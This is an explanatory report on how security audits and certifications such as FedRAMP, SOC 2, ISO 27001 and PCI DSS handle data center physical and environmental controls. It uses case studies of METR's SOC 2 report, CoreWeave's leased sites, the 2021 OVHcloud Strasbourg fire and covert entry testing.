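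Under FedRAMP's new rules, a provider can rely on card readers alone, without guards. The old rules required devices "AND guards", according to Cloudaware's *PE-3 Physical Access Control (L)(M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of the earlier requirements. FedRAMP's current page still seems to make guards compulsory because part of the sentence is missing, leaving the options as "one or more of: guards". The full text is in *PE-3 Physical Access Control* on myctrl.tools, a reference site to which FedRAMP links. It lets the organization choose access control systems or devices, guards, or both.

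This change may make little difference, because NIST defines guards broadly. In its discussion of PE-3, which myctrl.tools reproduces, NIST says guards can be professional security staff, administrative staff or system users, so a receptionist could have satisfied the old rule. NIST also doesn't specify the type of log, and GSA accepts a handwritten one.

To test the controls, assessors have a companion volume from NIST, SP 800-53A, which uses three methods.

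| Method | What the assessor does | How this could work for PE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads documents and records, and inspects equipment | Reads access logs, the inventory of keys and the dates of lock changes |
| Interview | Questions the people responsible | Asks a guard what happens when a person isn't on the list |
| Test | Operates something and compares the result with what should happen | Tries locks, keys and card readers |

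Some controls need only two of the methods. For PE-1, the policy control, an O'Reilly assessment handbook lists documents to examine and people to interview. NIST describes the procedures in SP 800-53A as a flexible starting point that assessors can adapt, so two assessors may test the same door differently.

AT&T's *Apx M12 Physical and Environmental Protection High Impact* (2018) is a form for recording such tests, based on an older edition of SP 800-53A. For each requirement, the assessor notes the documents, the people interviewed and the findings, then initials and dates the entry. One requirement is that keys, locks and card readers work properly and receive regular maintenance. The test step is to verify that these devices function properly, but the form doesn't explain how.

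FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to review the "actual measures" and illustrates verification and validation with a firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the outside. The provider first checks that the blocking rules are in place and then that the firewall blocks traffic. For a door, the equivalent would be to check that the system has cancelled a badge and then try the badge to see whether the reader rejects it. Watching an employee badge in would be a weaker test, because it doesn't show that the reader refuses invalid badges. The rules don't spell out this two-step check for buildings, and they treat penetration testing as a separate control.

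### Visits to the buildings

The 2026 assessment rules don't mention site visits, so they leave open whether an assessor must enter a data center, how many to choose if the provider has dozens, and whether a video call is enough. The natural reading seems to be that reviewing the "actual measures" requires a visit for a physical measure such as a fence, but FedRAMP's explanation of the phrase mentions software code, not buildings.

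Data Center Dynamics quotes FedRAMP as saying that assessments, including those of physical controls, were "usually performed onsite". In May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, FedRAMP allowed remote tests of certain data centers (Edwards, 2021, *FedRAMP Issues Guidance on Remote Data Center Testing*). The exception covered both initial and yearly assessments, according to MeriTalk. To use it, an assessor needed permission from the authorizing official, who accepts the risk of using the service for an agency. The assessor also had to describe all remote tests, and any changes to the usual steps, in the Security Assessment Plan.

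Data Center Dynamics expected FedRAMP to drop the exception after the pandemic. The 2026 rules eliminate the separate assessment plan and the separate assessment report. FedRAMP expects the provider to put this information in the Security Decision Record, where the assessor adds a high-level summary of the process and findings for each control. An agency that wants to know whether anyone visited the building should look there, and ask if the summary doesn't cover this.

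An in-person visit may also be brief. In its advice on remote assessments during the pandemic, Coalfire recommends setting aside two hours for a data center, compared with "well under an hour" for a normal in-person walk-through. Remote visits also need more preparation, including trial runs. Coalfire warns that the assessor may not see everything and may lack live access to visitor logs or badge data. Its list of things to look for includes locks and readers on side rooms, cages and cabinets, and how each site checks in visitors.

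An assessor with less than an hour can see whether the doors close, the cameras exist and the receptionist asks for identification, but has little time to check emergency lighting, fire systems, power shutoffs and water valves, which are all on the Class C list. Much of the evidence on these controls probably comes from documents and interviews.

FedRAMP's rules allow providers with many buildings to use "representative samples as appropriate" and require them to document and explain those samples. The rules set no minimum sample size, such as the IAF's square root of the number of sites. They are addressed to the provider, while PCI DSS requires the assessor to choose the sample without the company's influence. A FedRAMP assessor could presumably reject a poor sample, but the rules don't require the assessor to choose the buildings or to pick different ones the next year.

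FedRAMP says that many modern services don't need samples because software can check most of their security measures continuously. Software can check firewall settings this way, and some parts of badge systems, for example by comparing every active badge with a staff list, but it can't detect whether a shutoff valve has rusted in place.

An older FedRAMP guide for presenting assessment results called for assessors to describe their sampling and list the inherited controls they had excluded from testing. That list is important when a service rents its space and inherits its host's building security, because the service's own assessor may never look at the building.

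### Yearly tests and open faults

Providers at Classes B, C and D need an independent assessment every year, but FedRAMP requires each assessment to cover only some of the Rev5 controls. For all three classes, PE-3 is the only PE control required every year. The other PE controls, such as fire protection and emergency power, must be assessed at least once every three years.

A Class D provider could therefore go through a yearly assessment that covers one of its 26 physical controls and enhancements. FedRAMP recommends including all the controls every year, but a provider that wants to save money can decline. The government had more say under the previous system. According to FedRAMP's *CSP Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide* (2018), the assessor tested a fixed list plus additional controls that the authorizing official selected. An official worried about a provider's generators could add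 emergency power to that year's test. The new assessment rules contain no such provision.

The three-year limit also applies to controls, not buildings. Suppose a provider has 30 data centers and its assessor visits three each year. After three years the assessor has seen at most nine, but the provider has met the rule if those visits and the documents covered every control. At least 21 buildings could go unvisited for much longer.

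The provider must include any failed control in the next assessment. The assessor's overall summary must list failures and points of dispute, and the provider must include this summary in its certification package. The provider may change the summary's layout but not its meaning, and the assessor must check that the meaning is unchanged.

NIST's usual tool for following up on faults is CA-5, the plan of action and milestones, which lists each known weakness and when the organization intends to fix it. CA-5 isn't required for any of the three classes, though a provider may keep such a plan anyway. FedRAMP's separate rules on vulnerabilities include expectations for repair, but the assessment rules don't set a deadline. If an assessor found a stuck water valve in March 2027, the agencies that use the service could read about it in the package, but an independent assessor might not check the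 valve again until March 2028. An agency with important data in that building would do better to ask the provider for a repair date and a photograph of the work.

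## Companies that rent their computers and rely on another company's audit

A company can pass all four audits without owning a data center or even a server. Its auditor accepts evidence from the company that runs the building (the host) and mainly examines how the tenant supervises the host.

| | What the tenant shows for the building | What the tenant's own auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A list of the controls it assumes the host runs | Whether the tenant monitors the host, for example by reading the host's report |
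| ISO 27001 | Its agreement with the host and its reviews of the host | Whether the tenant manages suppliers as the standard and its own policies require |
| PCI DSS | The host's Attestation of Compliance and a record of who is responsible for what | Whether these documents are current and cover the right requirements |
| FedRAMP | The host's own certification | The controls that the tenant runs itself |

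Under ISO 27001, the host is a supplier, covered by controls 5.19 to 5.23 in Annex A. Control 5.23 deals with cloud services. A certificate can list a building that another company runs. One certificate from BSI, a British certification body, lists a Lille address of the French cloud company Scaleway and "Iron Mountain AMS1 Colocation" in the Netherlands. The holder is probably one of Iron Mountain's tenants there, so its certificate is poor evidence about Iron Mountain's physical security.

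### Carve-out and inclusive reports

In a SOC 2 report, a host is a "subservice organization", a supplier whose controls the company needs to keep its promises to customers. The report can treat the supplier in one of two ways. Under the carve-out method, the company names the service it buys but leaves the supplier's controls out of its description, and its auditor doesn't test them. The company lists the types of control it assumes the supplier runs, called complementary subservice organization controls. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's controls and the auditor tests them too. The supplier's management must provide its own description and sign its own assertion.

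Most companies choose the carve-out, according to Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use* (2022). A host usually has its own SOC 2 report and doesn't want the trouble or expense of joining a customer's audit. The few that choose the inclusive method mostly have a small supplier without a report. Under either method, the company must disclose that it uses the supplier.

A company can carve out a supplier that has never had a SOC audit, although its customers may then ask about the gap, according to HBS's *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization*. The AICPA doesn't allow carve-outs in its separate examination of an organization's whole cybersecurity program. In that examination, management is responsible for every control, including those that a third party performs, according to an AICPA comparison on the website of the US Department of Labor (2022).

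A company that carves out its host still has to monitor it, which Wolf & Company's *Practical Steps for Monitoring Subservice Organizations* describes as a requirement of the AICPA's framework. *SOC 2 Physical Security in a Remote-First World* (Kiel, 2026) describes some clients of the audit firm Linford & Co who hand over their cloud provider's SOC 2 report and assume that is enough. Kiel expects a documented review of that report every year.

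The review should also identify the controls that the host expects its customers to run, such as telling the host which employees have left. For a company that keeps its own machines in a rented data center, Kiel also asks for the company's list of people authorized to visit them. If the host's report doesn't list the customer's duties, a tenant who relies on the report to identify them might never check its own badges.

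### How a cloud customer meets PCI DSS

AWS tells customers who keep card data in its cloud to download its Attestation of Compliance, record in a "shared responsibility matrix" that AWS covers PCI DSS requirements 9.2 and 9.3, and keep both documents current for the assessor. AWS calls this a "quick win" that takes little effort. A company with many AWS accounts needs to do it only once.

The PCI DSS testing procedure is for assessors to observe the entry controls. AWS repeats that procedure but lists the testing method as "examine". The customer's assessor reads AWS's attestation, while AWS's own assessor observes the entry controls. If AWS's assessor visits a sample of buildings, every customer relies on the same sample.

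### One good audit or hundreds of visits

Inheritance makes sense for a shared building. Suppose 300 tenants each send an auditor for a one-hour walk-through. The host would have to escort 300 strangers past its customers' servers to show them the same reception desk, doors and cameras. None would have time to compare the active badges with personnel records, and the host would have good reason not to show those records to all of them. One auditor working for the host could get the records and spend a week on them. The 300 visits would probably all miss the same things, so they would also be poor checks on one another.

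Relying on the provider's audit also gives the tenant's auditor more time to examine the tenant. Kiel considers customers' own configuration mistakes the biggest security problem in the cloud, and a visit to the data center wouldn't reveal them. A small company that moves from a server cupboard to a large cloud provider probably gets much better physical security than it could afford on its own.

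The disadvantage is that tenants also inherit the audit's mistakes. If the host's auditor overlooks a faulty door, the tenants' auditors will not find it, because they do not inspect the data center themselves.

### METR's report

METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Its partners sometimes trust it with secrets, such as the performance or even the existence of unreleased models. It runs its tests on a platform hosted mostly on AWS and has published the platform's SOC 2 report.

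METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report on the design of its controls as of August 1, 2025. It covers only the security category. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed the opinion in December 2025.

METR lists its own controls for the criteria on passwords, encryption and network access, but none for CC6.4, which covers physical access. It says it contracts with AWS for the physical security of its production systems, so "this criterion is the responsibility of the subservice organization". METR shares responsibility for CC6.5, which covers disposal, with AWS. METR requires a certificate of destruction for each of its own devices that it destroys, and AWS destroys the hardware that runs the platform.

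The report lists two controls that METR assumes AWS runs. They make AWS responsible for physical security at the data centers that host METR's systems and for destroying the hardware, but they don't describe how AWS does either. A METR partner can't tell from them whether AWS has guards or how fast it cancels a badge.

| Question | Did METR's auditor examine it? |
|---|---|
| Does the description match the platform that METR built? | Yes |
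| Are METR's own controls suitably designed? | Yes, as of August 1, 2025 |
| Did METR's controls work over a period? | No, because this is a Type 1 report |
| Does AWS keep unauthorized people out of its data centers? | No, because METR carved AWS out |
| Does AWS destroy old disks? | No, for the same reason |
| Do the data centers have working generators and fire protection? | No, because METR carved AWS out and didn't include availability |

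Insight Assurance states that it did not evaluate the design or operation of AWS's controls. In its opinion, METR's controls achieve METR's commitments only if METR carried them out and AWS applied the controls that METR assumed it would.

To supervise AWS, METR's management reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year or delegates the review. A Type 1 audit can show that this plan is sensible, but not that anyone regularly reads the report. METR also claims to monitor AWS through its daily operations, which would reveal an outage but would be unlikely to reveal an intruder in a data hall.

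METR also lists no control under CC6.4 on who may enter its offices. Kiel argues that when staff work remotely, the criterion extends to their laptops, because someone who steals one may get at the same data as someone who breaks into the server room. METR encrypts portable devices and manages them centrally, but it lists those controls under other criteria.

A partner who wants evidence about the buildings needs AWS's own Type 2 report for a period that includes August 1, 2025. Even then, the two reports may be hard to connect, because METR's infrastructure list names AWS services for computing, storage and databases but no Region or building.

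### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP built inheritance into its newer route, 20x, from the start. FedRAMP (2025) published the route's first ten outcome statements, called indicators, in May 2025. Their 51 numbered requirements covered subjects such as encryption, logging, staff training and recovery from incidents, but none covered physical access.

The omission was reasonable because the indicators applied only to Low-level services that ran on a cloud service FedRAMP had already authorized. An assessor had therefore already examined the host under the older rules, including their PE controls. The new service also had to use mainly cloud-native tools, and any outside services it used needed FedRAMP authorization too. The new service's only formal connection to the data center's physical security was one of the 51 requirements, which was to confirm regularly that services handling federal information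 were still authorized.

The current list, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), is longer and more detailed but leaves the same gap. Nearly all of its 46 indicators have a list of related controls from SP 800-53. None of those lists includes a control from the physical and environmental protection (PE) family or from the media protection family, which covers the wiping and destruction of disks. FedRAMP revised many of the lists on October 13, 2026, mostly by adding controls, but it also removed an equipment maintenance control from the only two indicators that had it.

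Some indicators relate indirectly to the building's physical security. The recovery planning indicators refer to controls on alternate storage and processing sites, which could keep a service running after a fire. The two supply chain risk indicators refer to a control on external services, so a careful provider might use them to justify checking its landlord's guards. An assessor may also inspect a door, but 20x has no indicator that gives a specific outcome to judge it against.

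Class A, for which a SOC 2 Type 2 report is enough, can involve even less evidence about the building. In its July announcement, FedRAMP (2026) does not require that report to cover the host. A start-up could therefore qualify with a report that, like METR's, assigns CC6.4 to a cloud company. Other audits cover the buildings if the host is AWS, but there may be no audit evidence about the building if the host is a small data center with no SOC 2 report. Once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher.

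Class D still fell under Rev5 in 2026, so its providers had to address the PE controls. FedRAMP planned to pilot a 20x version of Class D late that year and offer it formally in early 2027.

Rev5 closes to new applicants in June 2027, and it isn't clear what rule will then cover the buildings. Little will change at first for a service that runs on a large host with an existing Rev5 certification. But under the current indicators, a company that builds its own data centers and applies in, say, autumn 2027 could be certified without meeting any stated requirement for fences, guards or fire protection. Services that ran on its cloud would then rely on a certified host whose buildings might never have been examined for FedRAMP. The same could happen with established hosts when their Rev5 certifications end, probably by 2029.

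FedRAMP could solve this by adding physical indicators, perhaps with Class D, or by accepting a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit of the building. It could also keep the PE list for companies that run their own data centers. FedRAMP gives dates for Class D in its July announcement but doesn't mention buildings.

### CoreWeave and its landlords

CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and its customers include OpenAI, Google and Mistral. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it operated 43 data centers at the end of 2025. It leases the space or pays for a license to use it, and tells investors it does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities". It has begun to develop its own data centers, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

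CoreWeave's *Trust Center* shows badges for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and two related ISO standards. CoreWeave lists the status of its certifications by product, not by building. For example, it has announced that its SOC 2 Type 2 audit covers its Bare Metal service, which rents out whole servers, and its Kubernetes service, which manages customers' software across many servers. CoreWeave shares the full reports only on request and under a non-disclosure agreement.

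On its security page, CoreWeave also describes fenced sites without visible signs, guards at all hours, cameras at every access point and locked cabinets, and says employees can enter only with biometric identification. It doesn't specify which of these measures it runs and which its landlords run. In its annual report, CoreWeave warns that it may not control the generators and fuel tanks in a leased building, and that it could depend on the landlord to restore power after an outage.

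CoreWeave requires its data center landlords to maintain compliance with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout their contracts. This clause is useful, but its public wording is loose enough that a landlord might argue that it can provide a Type 1 report, a report without the availability heading, or one that covers its other buildings. CoreWeave's *Compliance programs* also uses cautious wording about CoreWeave itself, referring to "alignment" with the standards and to outside assessments "where available".

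Besides collecting certificates, CoreWeave reviews its landlords' security measures. Its job advertisement *Data Center Physical Security Specialist* describes someone who would conduct audits, handle requests to grant and revoke access, and deal with the landlords. An employee who regularly compares the access list with the people who still work there could find a forgotten badge that an auditor's sample would miss.

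Several companies can separate a service's users from the data center it runs in. In Denton, Texas, the landlord is Core Scientific, which has been converting bitcoin-mining buildings for AI and holds the site under a ground lease rather than owning the land. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that 260 megawatts of the site are under contract to CoreWeave and that the likely user is OpenAI. A person using a chatbot could therefore depend on a landlord three companies away for physical security.

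Core Scientific has also arranged to transfer its leases and its CoreWeave agreements to separate subsidiaries, so a customer would need to check that an audit report names the company that now runs the building. CoreWeave has other landlords, including Applied Digital, which has leased it new buildings in Ellendale, North Dakota, under leases of about 15 years.

An outsider can find the landlord's name in the public documents, but would have to request an audit report on the Denton buildings themselves from CoreWeave or Core Scientific. The report should name each building and give the dates that the tests cover, as Digital Realty's does.

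### Where the chain can break

The two reports may cover different periods. Suppose that CoreWeave's report ran from October 2025 to September 2026, and a landlord's report followed the calendar year, as Digital Realty's does. A customer who read both in November 2026 would have evidence about the landlord's physical security for only the first three of the twelve months, because the landlord's 2026 report would not come out until the following spring. Companies often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from the supplier's management that nothing important has changed.

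New buildings make this worse. CoreWeave had 10 data centers at the end of 2023, 32 a year later and 43 at the end of 2025, so at least 11 of the 43 had been in its network for less than a year. A landlord can't provide a year of records for a building that has been open for only a few months, so the best available evidence may be a Type 1 report or a Type 2 report that covers only those months.

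The reports may also cover different sites. A landlord with 20 buildings could have a clean SOC 2 report on 18 of them, while a customer's servers are in one of the other two. The customer can't check this without knowing which building they are in, and a certificate for a product doesn't identify the building.

The customer also has to review the supplier's audit report. Schellman advises companies to check whether the supplier's auditor gave a clean opinion, whether any exceptions affect the service they use, and whether they are carrying out the controls the supplier expects of them. The review takes an hour or two and requires some knowledge of the building. When an auditor asks for proof of the review, the company usually provides a signed, dated form, which does little to show how carefully the reviewer read the report.

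An exception can go unmentioned in later reports even when everyone does their job. Suppose a landlord's auditor finds that one of 25 people who left still had a working badge, records the exception, and still gives a clean opinion. The cloud company's reviewer reads the report and reasonably decides that the exception is minor. The cloud company has carved out the landlord, so its own report doesn't mention the badge. A software firm that runs on this cloud then carves out the cloud company. A hospital that buys the software receives a report that lists physical access as another company's responsibility and doesn't mention the exception.

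The hospital could try to trace the audits back to the landlord, but only certain groups may read a SOC 2 report, and the landlord may not include a customer of its customer's customer among them. Contracts that require suppliers to report incidents, as CoreWeave's do, don't solve the problem either, because a badge that should have been cancelled isn't an incident until someone uses it.

A large customer can avoid much of this by asking the cloud company which building holds its servers and requiring in the contract that the cloud company provide the landlord's report on that building, along with its own notes on any exceptions. A hospital buying one software subscription probably can't get the same information.

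## The 2021 OVHcloud fire and what its certificates covered

On March 10, 2021, a fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg, France, and damaged two neighboring ones. The site belonged to OVHcloud, a French cloud company whose legal documents still use its former name, OVH. The destroyed building, SBG2, had smoke detectors and staff on site at night but no automatic fire suppression. It was listed on an ISO 27001 certificate, so the fire is a rare chance to compare the environmental controls with an actual loss.

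### The night of the fire

BEA-RI, the French office that investigates industrial accidents, sent two investigators to the site the next day. Its *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) places the start of the fire in two ground-floor rooms of SBG2. One held lead batteries and the other an inverter connected to them, which supplied the servers with steady power. Video shows fire breaking out in both rooms at almost the same time.

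| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 a.m. | An alarm sounds in the guard post |
| 12:37 | The guard finds thick black smoke in one of the power rooms |
| 12:42 | OVHcloud calls the fire service |
| 12:59 | Firefighters arrive |
| 1:13 | OVHcloud shuts off SBG2's backup power |
| 1:42 | The whole floor above the power rooms is burning |
| 1:50 | The electricity network company cuts the site's supply from a substation |
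| 2:00 | The whole building is burning |
| About 2:30 | The site is electrically safe enough for firefighters to use large amounts of water |
| 2:57 | A fireboat arrives on the Rhine harbor |
| 10:02 | The fire is out |

Detection worked well, and staff evacuated the building within four minutes of the alarm. Nobody was hurt. But smoke set off detectors on every floor within 15 minutes, which BEA-RI took as a sign that air moved easily through the building. OVHcloud had designed SBG2 to cool its servers with outside air, so the facade had openings. The wooden floors had a treatment meant to resist fire for one hour. The local fire service published its own findings in March 2022. It found that two interior courtyards had acted as chimneys, according to a summary in *OVH data center fire (2021) report* (Donelan, 2022).

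The firefighters could not safely spray much water while the equipment was live. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* reports that the fire service described electric arcs more than a meter long around the door of the power room. The site had no main switch that was easy to reach in a fire. Its generators would start automatically if the grid supply failed, so OVHcloud's staff had to disable them before the network company cut the power. The batteries then supplied electricity for about another 20 minutes. The firefighters were therefore delayed by backup power, which customers look for in an audit report.

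The firefighters were also short of water. BEA-RI found that they had one hydrant, which delivered less than the 60 cubic meters an hour that the rules for the site's generators required. OVH (2022) replied that there was a second hydrant about 150 meters from the first, though it did not know whether anyone had used it. The company also argued that the flow had probably met the building permit's requirements, because an approved inspection body did not comment on it in its final report. That is weak evidence, since the inspectors may not have measured the flow.

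The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in SBG1, which consisted of stacked containers. SBG3 suffered less, partly because it had a wall designed to hold back fire for two hours, although people had left some fire doors open during the evacuation. About 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point. Baxtel's *Strasbourg fire could cost OVHcloud €105 million ($122m)* takes the €105 million figure from a filing OVHcloud made before its stock market listing, and puts the number of affected customers at up to 65,000.

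BEA-RI did not establish why the fire started. Experts appointed by a court to examine the equipment had not yet reported. Moisture was one possible cause, because a sensor behind the inverter had recorded unusual humidity from about 11:15 p.m. Another was a maintenance error, because technicians had worked on the inverter that morning after it repeatedly switched into bypass mode for no known reason.

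### Which certificates covered SBG2

The clearest evidence is KPMG's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 Information Security Management Certificate of Approval* (2018), which a customer posted online. It lists SBG2 and SBG1 among nine data centers in France and Canada. The certificate covers only OVHcloud's private cloud, a service that gives each customer its own servers, so a customer who rented another service in SBG2 could not rely on it. It was valid until March 4, 2021, six days before the fire.

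OVHcloud may have replaced KPMG's certificate before it expired. *Certificat* (2025), from the French certification body LNE, expires on February 3, 2027. Counting back two three-year cycles gives early February 2021, so an LNE certificate could have taken effect shortly before KPMG's ended. OVHcloud (2021) announced that it had extended ISO 27001 certification to most of its cloud products after an LNE audit, but the announcement doesn't name any buildings or give the certificate's date.

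The company's dedicated servers had a separate certificate. OVHcloud's *Dedicated Servers are ISO 27001 certified* dates it to March 14, and the 2021 announcement gives the year as 2019. A normal three-year term would have included the night of the fire, but it is unclear whether the certificate covered SBG2.

The SOC reports are older. OVHcloud's *Dedicated Cloud has been issued SOC 1 (SSAE 16 and ISAE 3402)* (2015) refers to a KPMG audit of three data centers in France and one in Canada. KPMG's opinion in OVH's *SOC 2 Type II Assurance Report* (2016) covers the private cloud for the year to November 2016. It applies only the security criteria, so the audit didn't have to cover criterion A1.2, on environmental protections and backups.

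OVH's *Service Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report-Type II* (2018) covers the following year and includes Strasbourg. It is more confusing because its cover lists security, confidentiality, availability and privacy, while KPMG's opinion refers only to the security criteria. A customer who read only the cover would have thought that an auditor had examined availability. It is unclear whether any SOC report covered SBG2 in 2021, or whether a later one included availability.

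OVHcloud also had a French government approval, obtained in early 2021 under SecNumCloud, a cloud services scheme run by the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. BEA-RI notes that ANSSI's approval allows companies such as OVHcloud to host data for public bodies and operators of vital services. After the fire, BEA-RI wanted ANSSI to take the data center industry's fire safety guide into account when certifying such companies.

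### SBG2 against the environmental controls

The table uses the current ISO 27001 controls, but certificates in 2021 still used the 2013 edition, in which the equivalent of control 7.5 was A.11.1.4, on protection against disasters, attacks and accidents. The table includes FedRAMP's PE controls only for comparison, since there is no sign that they applied to SBG2.

| Finding at Strasbourg | ISO 27001 | SOC 2, criterion A1.2 | FedRAMP's PE controls |
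|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic suppression | 7.5 requires protection but doesn't specify which kind | Depends on the company's objectives | PE-13 requires suppression, and Class C requires it to be automatic |
| Wooden floors and an open facade | No construction standard | No construction standard | No construction standard |
| No accessible main power switch | Not specified | Not specified | PE-10 requires an emergency shutoff from Class C up |
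| Too little water for firefighters | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| No system monitoring the batteries | 7.13 requires correct maintenance but not this method | Depends on the company's objectives | Not specified |

SBG2 could have met control 7.5 without automatic suppression. It had smoke detectors, extinguishers, trained staff and treated floors, and a company may accept whatever risk remains. KPMG's certificate supports this, because it listed SBG2 when none of the Strasbourg buildings had automatic suppression. The certificate isn't proof, since an auditor may have missed the problem or never visited the building.

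SBG2 could also have met A1.2, because the criterion doesn't state how much fire protection is enough. Digital Realty listed fire suppression among its controls, so Schellman looked for it. OVHcloud could have listed smoke detectors and staff with extinguishers instead, and an auditor would have found both. To report a failure, the auditor would have had to decide that these measures were too weak for the company's uptime promises. A good auditor might have done so for a six-level building with wooden floors.

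PE-13 is stricter because it explicitly requires suppression as well as detection, but an operator could argue that extinguishers are enough for the basic control. Gouvernement du Québec's *PE-13 Protection contre les incendies* (2026) refers, in French, to "devices and systems", and the edition of the NIST catalog that FedRAMP still used in 2021 gave handheld extinguishers as an example. SBG2 might therefore have passed at what is now Class B. It would have failed the current Class C list, which requires automatic suppression. It would probably have failed PE-10 as well, and a main switch might have helped almost as much as sprinklers that night.

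An audit of maintenance records, like Schellman's at Digital Realty, would not have helped, because OVHcloud would have passed it. BEA-RI found that OVHcloud had maintained the equipment regularly, and it found nothing unusual in the reports on the recent inverter repairs. No system monitored the condition of the batteries, and OVHcloud had no record of how the inverter was running when it failed. A better test would have been to ask why the inverter kept switching to bypass and whether anyone had found the cause.

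### Why the building had no automatic suppression

French law did not require a system to put out fires. Most of a data center falls under ordinary workplace rules, which require a fire alarm so that staff can get out but no such system. Stricter environmental rules apply to generators and rooms for charging batteries. BEA-RI found that SBG2's battery rooms should have met the fire-resistance requirements in those rules. OVH says they did, with walls rated for two hours and a door rated for one. The environmental rules did not clearly cover the separate inverter room, where the other fire started.

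ISO 27001 didn't require automatic suppression either, which is probably the main reason certification didn't lead OVHcloud to install it. An auditor could have questioned the company's risk assessment, but couldn't have cited a requirement in the standard for sprinklers or gas.

SOC criterion A1.2 would at least have made an auditor consider environmental protection, but the available opinions cover only security. The contractors listed in the 2018 SOC 3 report include sprinkler fitters and companies that maintained extinguishers and fire detectors in Canada. For France, the report lists contractors for guards, generators, batteries and air conditioning, but none for fire protection. OVHcloud may have maintained its French detectors itself, so the list proves little, but it would have given customers a good reason to ask about fire protection in France. KPMG stated that it had not examined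 this part of the report.

There is also good evidence that OVHcloud chose its level of fire protection. BEA-RI writes that the company chose not to install automatic suppression in any of its five Strasbourg buildings, and that it considered cost, speed and energy efficiency in its construction choices. OVH says the architect of SBG2 deliberately chose not to extend the floors past the facade, where they would have slowed the fire's spread upward. The company maintains that this broke no rule that applied to the building, and that the lack of automatic suppression was neither a legal violation nor a fault on its part. It adds that the industry's fire safety guide appeared ten years after the company designed SBG2.

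Making a design choice isn't the same as formally accepting a risk under ISO 27001, though. OVHcloud said in its SOC 3 report that it reviewed the private cloud's risks every year before its ISO 27001 audit, so there should be a record of how it rated a fire at SBG2, but that record isn't public. The auditors may have accepted a poor estimate if OVHcloud rated a total loss as very unlikely, and they should have noticed if it left out fire altogether.

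Automatic suppression might not have saved the building, because the fire began in two rooms at once. But it could have put water on the flames before the power was off and without endangering anyone. Even OVHcloud accepts that automatic suppression could have limited the spread.

### Backups in the same place

The fire did the most lasting harm to customers whose only backups burned with their servers. In early 2023, the commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to compensate two of them, France Bati Courtage and Bluepad. France Bati Courtage had paid for backups that the contract described as physically isolated from its server, and the court found that OVHcloud had broken this promise by keeping them in the same place. Both were first-instance judgments, open to appeal. They depended on what each customer had bought and did not establish that every cloud company must store backups at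 another site.

A SOC 2 audit that included availability could have caught this, because it would have judged the backups against the company's own commitments, much as the court judged them against the contract. An auditor who read the promise of physical isolation and then asked where a sample of backups was stored would have had a clear exception to report. Letting a company set its own standard works well here because the promise was specific, but OVHcloud had apparently made no such promise about sprinklers.

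In its SOC 3 report, OVH claims that its data centers have "a minimum geographical distance of 200km between them". This can't be true of individual buildings, because the same report describes seven data centers in Roubaix, and SBG1 and SBG2 stood side by side. OVH may have meant its sites, but a customer could easily have concluded that a copy of their data in another data center was safe from a fire.

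### What OVHcloud changed

After the fire, OVHcloud examined the fire risk at all its sites and started a program that it calls "hyper resilience". OVHcloud (2022) put the investment at €30 million and described SBG5, a new building in Strasbourg, as the first data center designed under it. In its reply to BEA-RI, OVH listed the main measures:

- automatic suppression at every site that lacked it
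- walls and floors that resist fire for two hours instead of one
- power and battery rooms in separate buildings where possible, and otherwise behind two-hour walls and floors
- shutters that close the ventilation openings when detectors find smoke
- remote switches to cut power zone by zone
- a water tank of 120 cubic meters in Strasbourg

Fire services had visited all of OVHcloud's sites within four months of the fire. The company also planned to study each site again after the work to measure how well the changes reduced the risk. These measures go well beyond control 7.5.

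The company also decided to stop building data centers with SBG2's cooling design. In July 2022, it was planning to close and dismantle RBX4 in Roubaix, the other data center that used it. LNE still listed RBX4 on the certificate of March 2025. The building may have been awaiting demolition or had new protection by then, but the certificate doesn't show which. For Strasbourg, it gives only a street address, while KPMG's 2018 certificate named SBG2.

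### The fire in Daejeon

A similar loss occurred on September 26, 2025, at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon. A lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving backup batteries, and the government had to shut down 647 of its systems. The fire also destroyed a storage service for civil servants that had no copy elsewhere, a failure to separate backups similar to the one in Strasbourg. After a battery fire in 2022 took down the messaging service Kakao, South Korea had amended its Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development to bring large private data centers into state disaster planning. But the interior ministry ran the Daejeon center itself, and the main law on government information systems was the Electronic Government Act. The type of battery also matters for any test of PE-13. BEA-RI warned in 2022 that gas or powder can help with a fire around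 lithium batteries, but that once the batteries themselves overheat, only large amounts of water both put out the fire and cool them. An assessor would therefore need to check that a suppression system exists and that it suits the batteries in the room.

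## Covert entry tests: what happens when someone tries to get in

A covert test is an authorized attempt to enter a building, or to bring in a forbidden object, without warning the guards. It can show how well doors and guards work without a loss like the Strasbourg fire, which showed how well SBG2's fire protection worked but destroyed the building.

An auditor who watches a reception desk for an hour will probably see only people who have a right to enter. A careless guard would let them in too, so the auditor can't tell whether the guard is careful. The guard also knows that the auditor is watching. A covert test checks whether a guard who doesn't know about the test will stop someone who has no right to enter.

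Records have a similar weakness. If a guard lets a stranger in without a signature, the visitor log has no entry for the visit, and an auditor could check every line without finding anything wrong.

### What the four regimes require

None of the four regimes requires a covert test of a building. The government's SP 800-53 catalog does include one, as enhancement CA-8(3). myctrl.tools' *CA-8(3) Facility Penetration Testing* reproduces the wording, which calls for attempts to "bypass or circumvent controls associated with physical access points". The organization decides how often to make these attempts and whether to announce them. An announced attempt could show whether a lock holds, but not whether the guards are normally alert.

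CA-8(3) is in the catalog's assessment and monitoring family, so it isn't one of the 51 PE entries. FedRAMP doesn't require it at any class.

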